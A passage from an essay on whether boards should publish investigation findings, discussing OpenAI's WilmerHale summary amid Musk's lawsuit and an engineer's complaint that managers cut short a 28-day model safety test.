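Boards that publish only a summary often have good reasons. Witnesses may be less candid if they expect the full report to be published, and junior employees have the most to fear. A public accusation could also ruin the career of an innocent executive before anyone has tested the claim. At an AI company, a full report might describe a security hole or a dangerous method.

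Publishing the lawyers' report carries an equally serious legal risk. The company may lose the right to keep the underlying interviews private, and opponents in court could demand the interview notes. OpenAI had an immediate reason to worry about this, because Musk had first sued it on 29 February 2024, eight days before it released the WilmerHale summary.

These reasons justify withholding names, interview notes and technical detail, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the conclusions on each allegation. A board that fears losing privilege can ask at the start for two documents, a confidential one with legal advice and a factual one for publication. OpenAI's board could have listed the main incidents its predecessors complained of and said whether the evidence supported each complaint. Altman might have benefited, since a specific finding in his favour would have been more persuasive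 than a statement of confidence from the directors who had kept him.

The engineer's case would be easier to publish because the details wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or copy the model. The committee could announce that managers had stopped a 28-day test after nine days, and that it had corrected the release notes and delayed the launch until the testers finished. It should tell the engineer first, and in more detail, because an employee who hears nothing may reasonably conclude that nobody investigated and take the evidence elsewhere.
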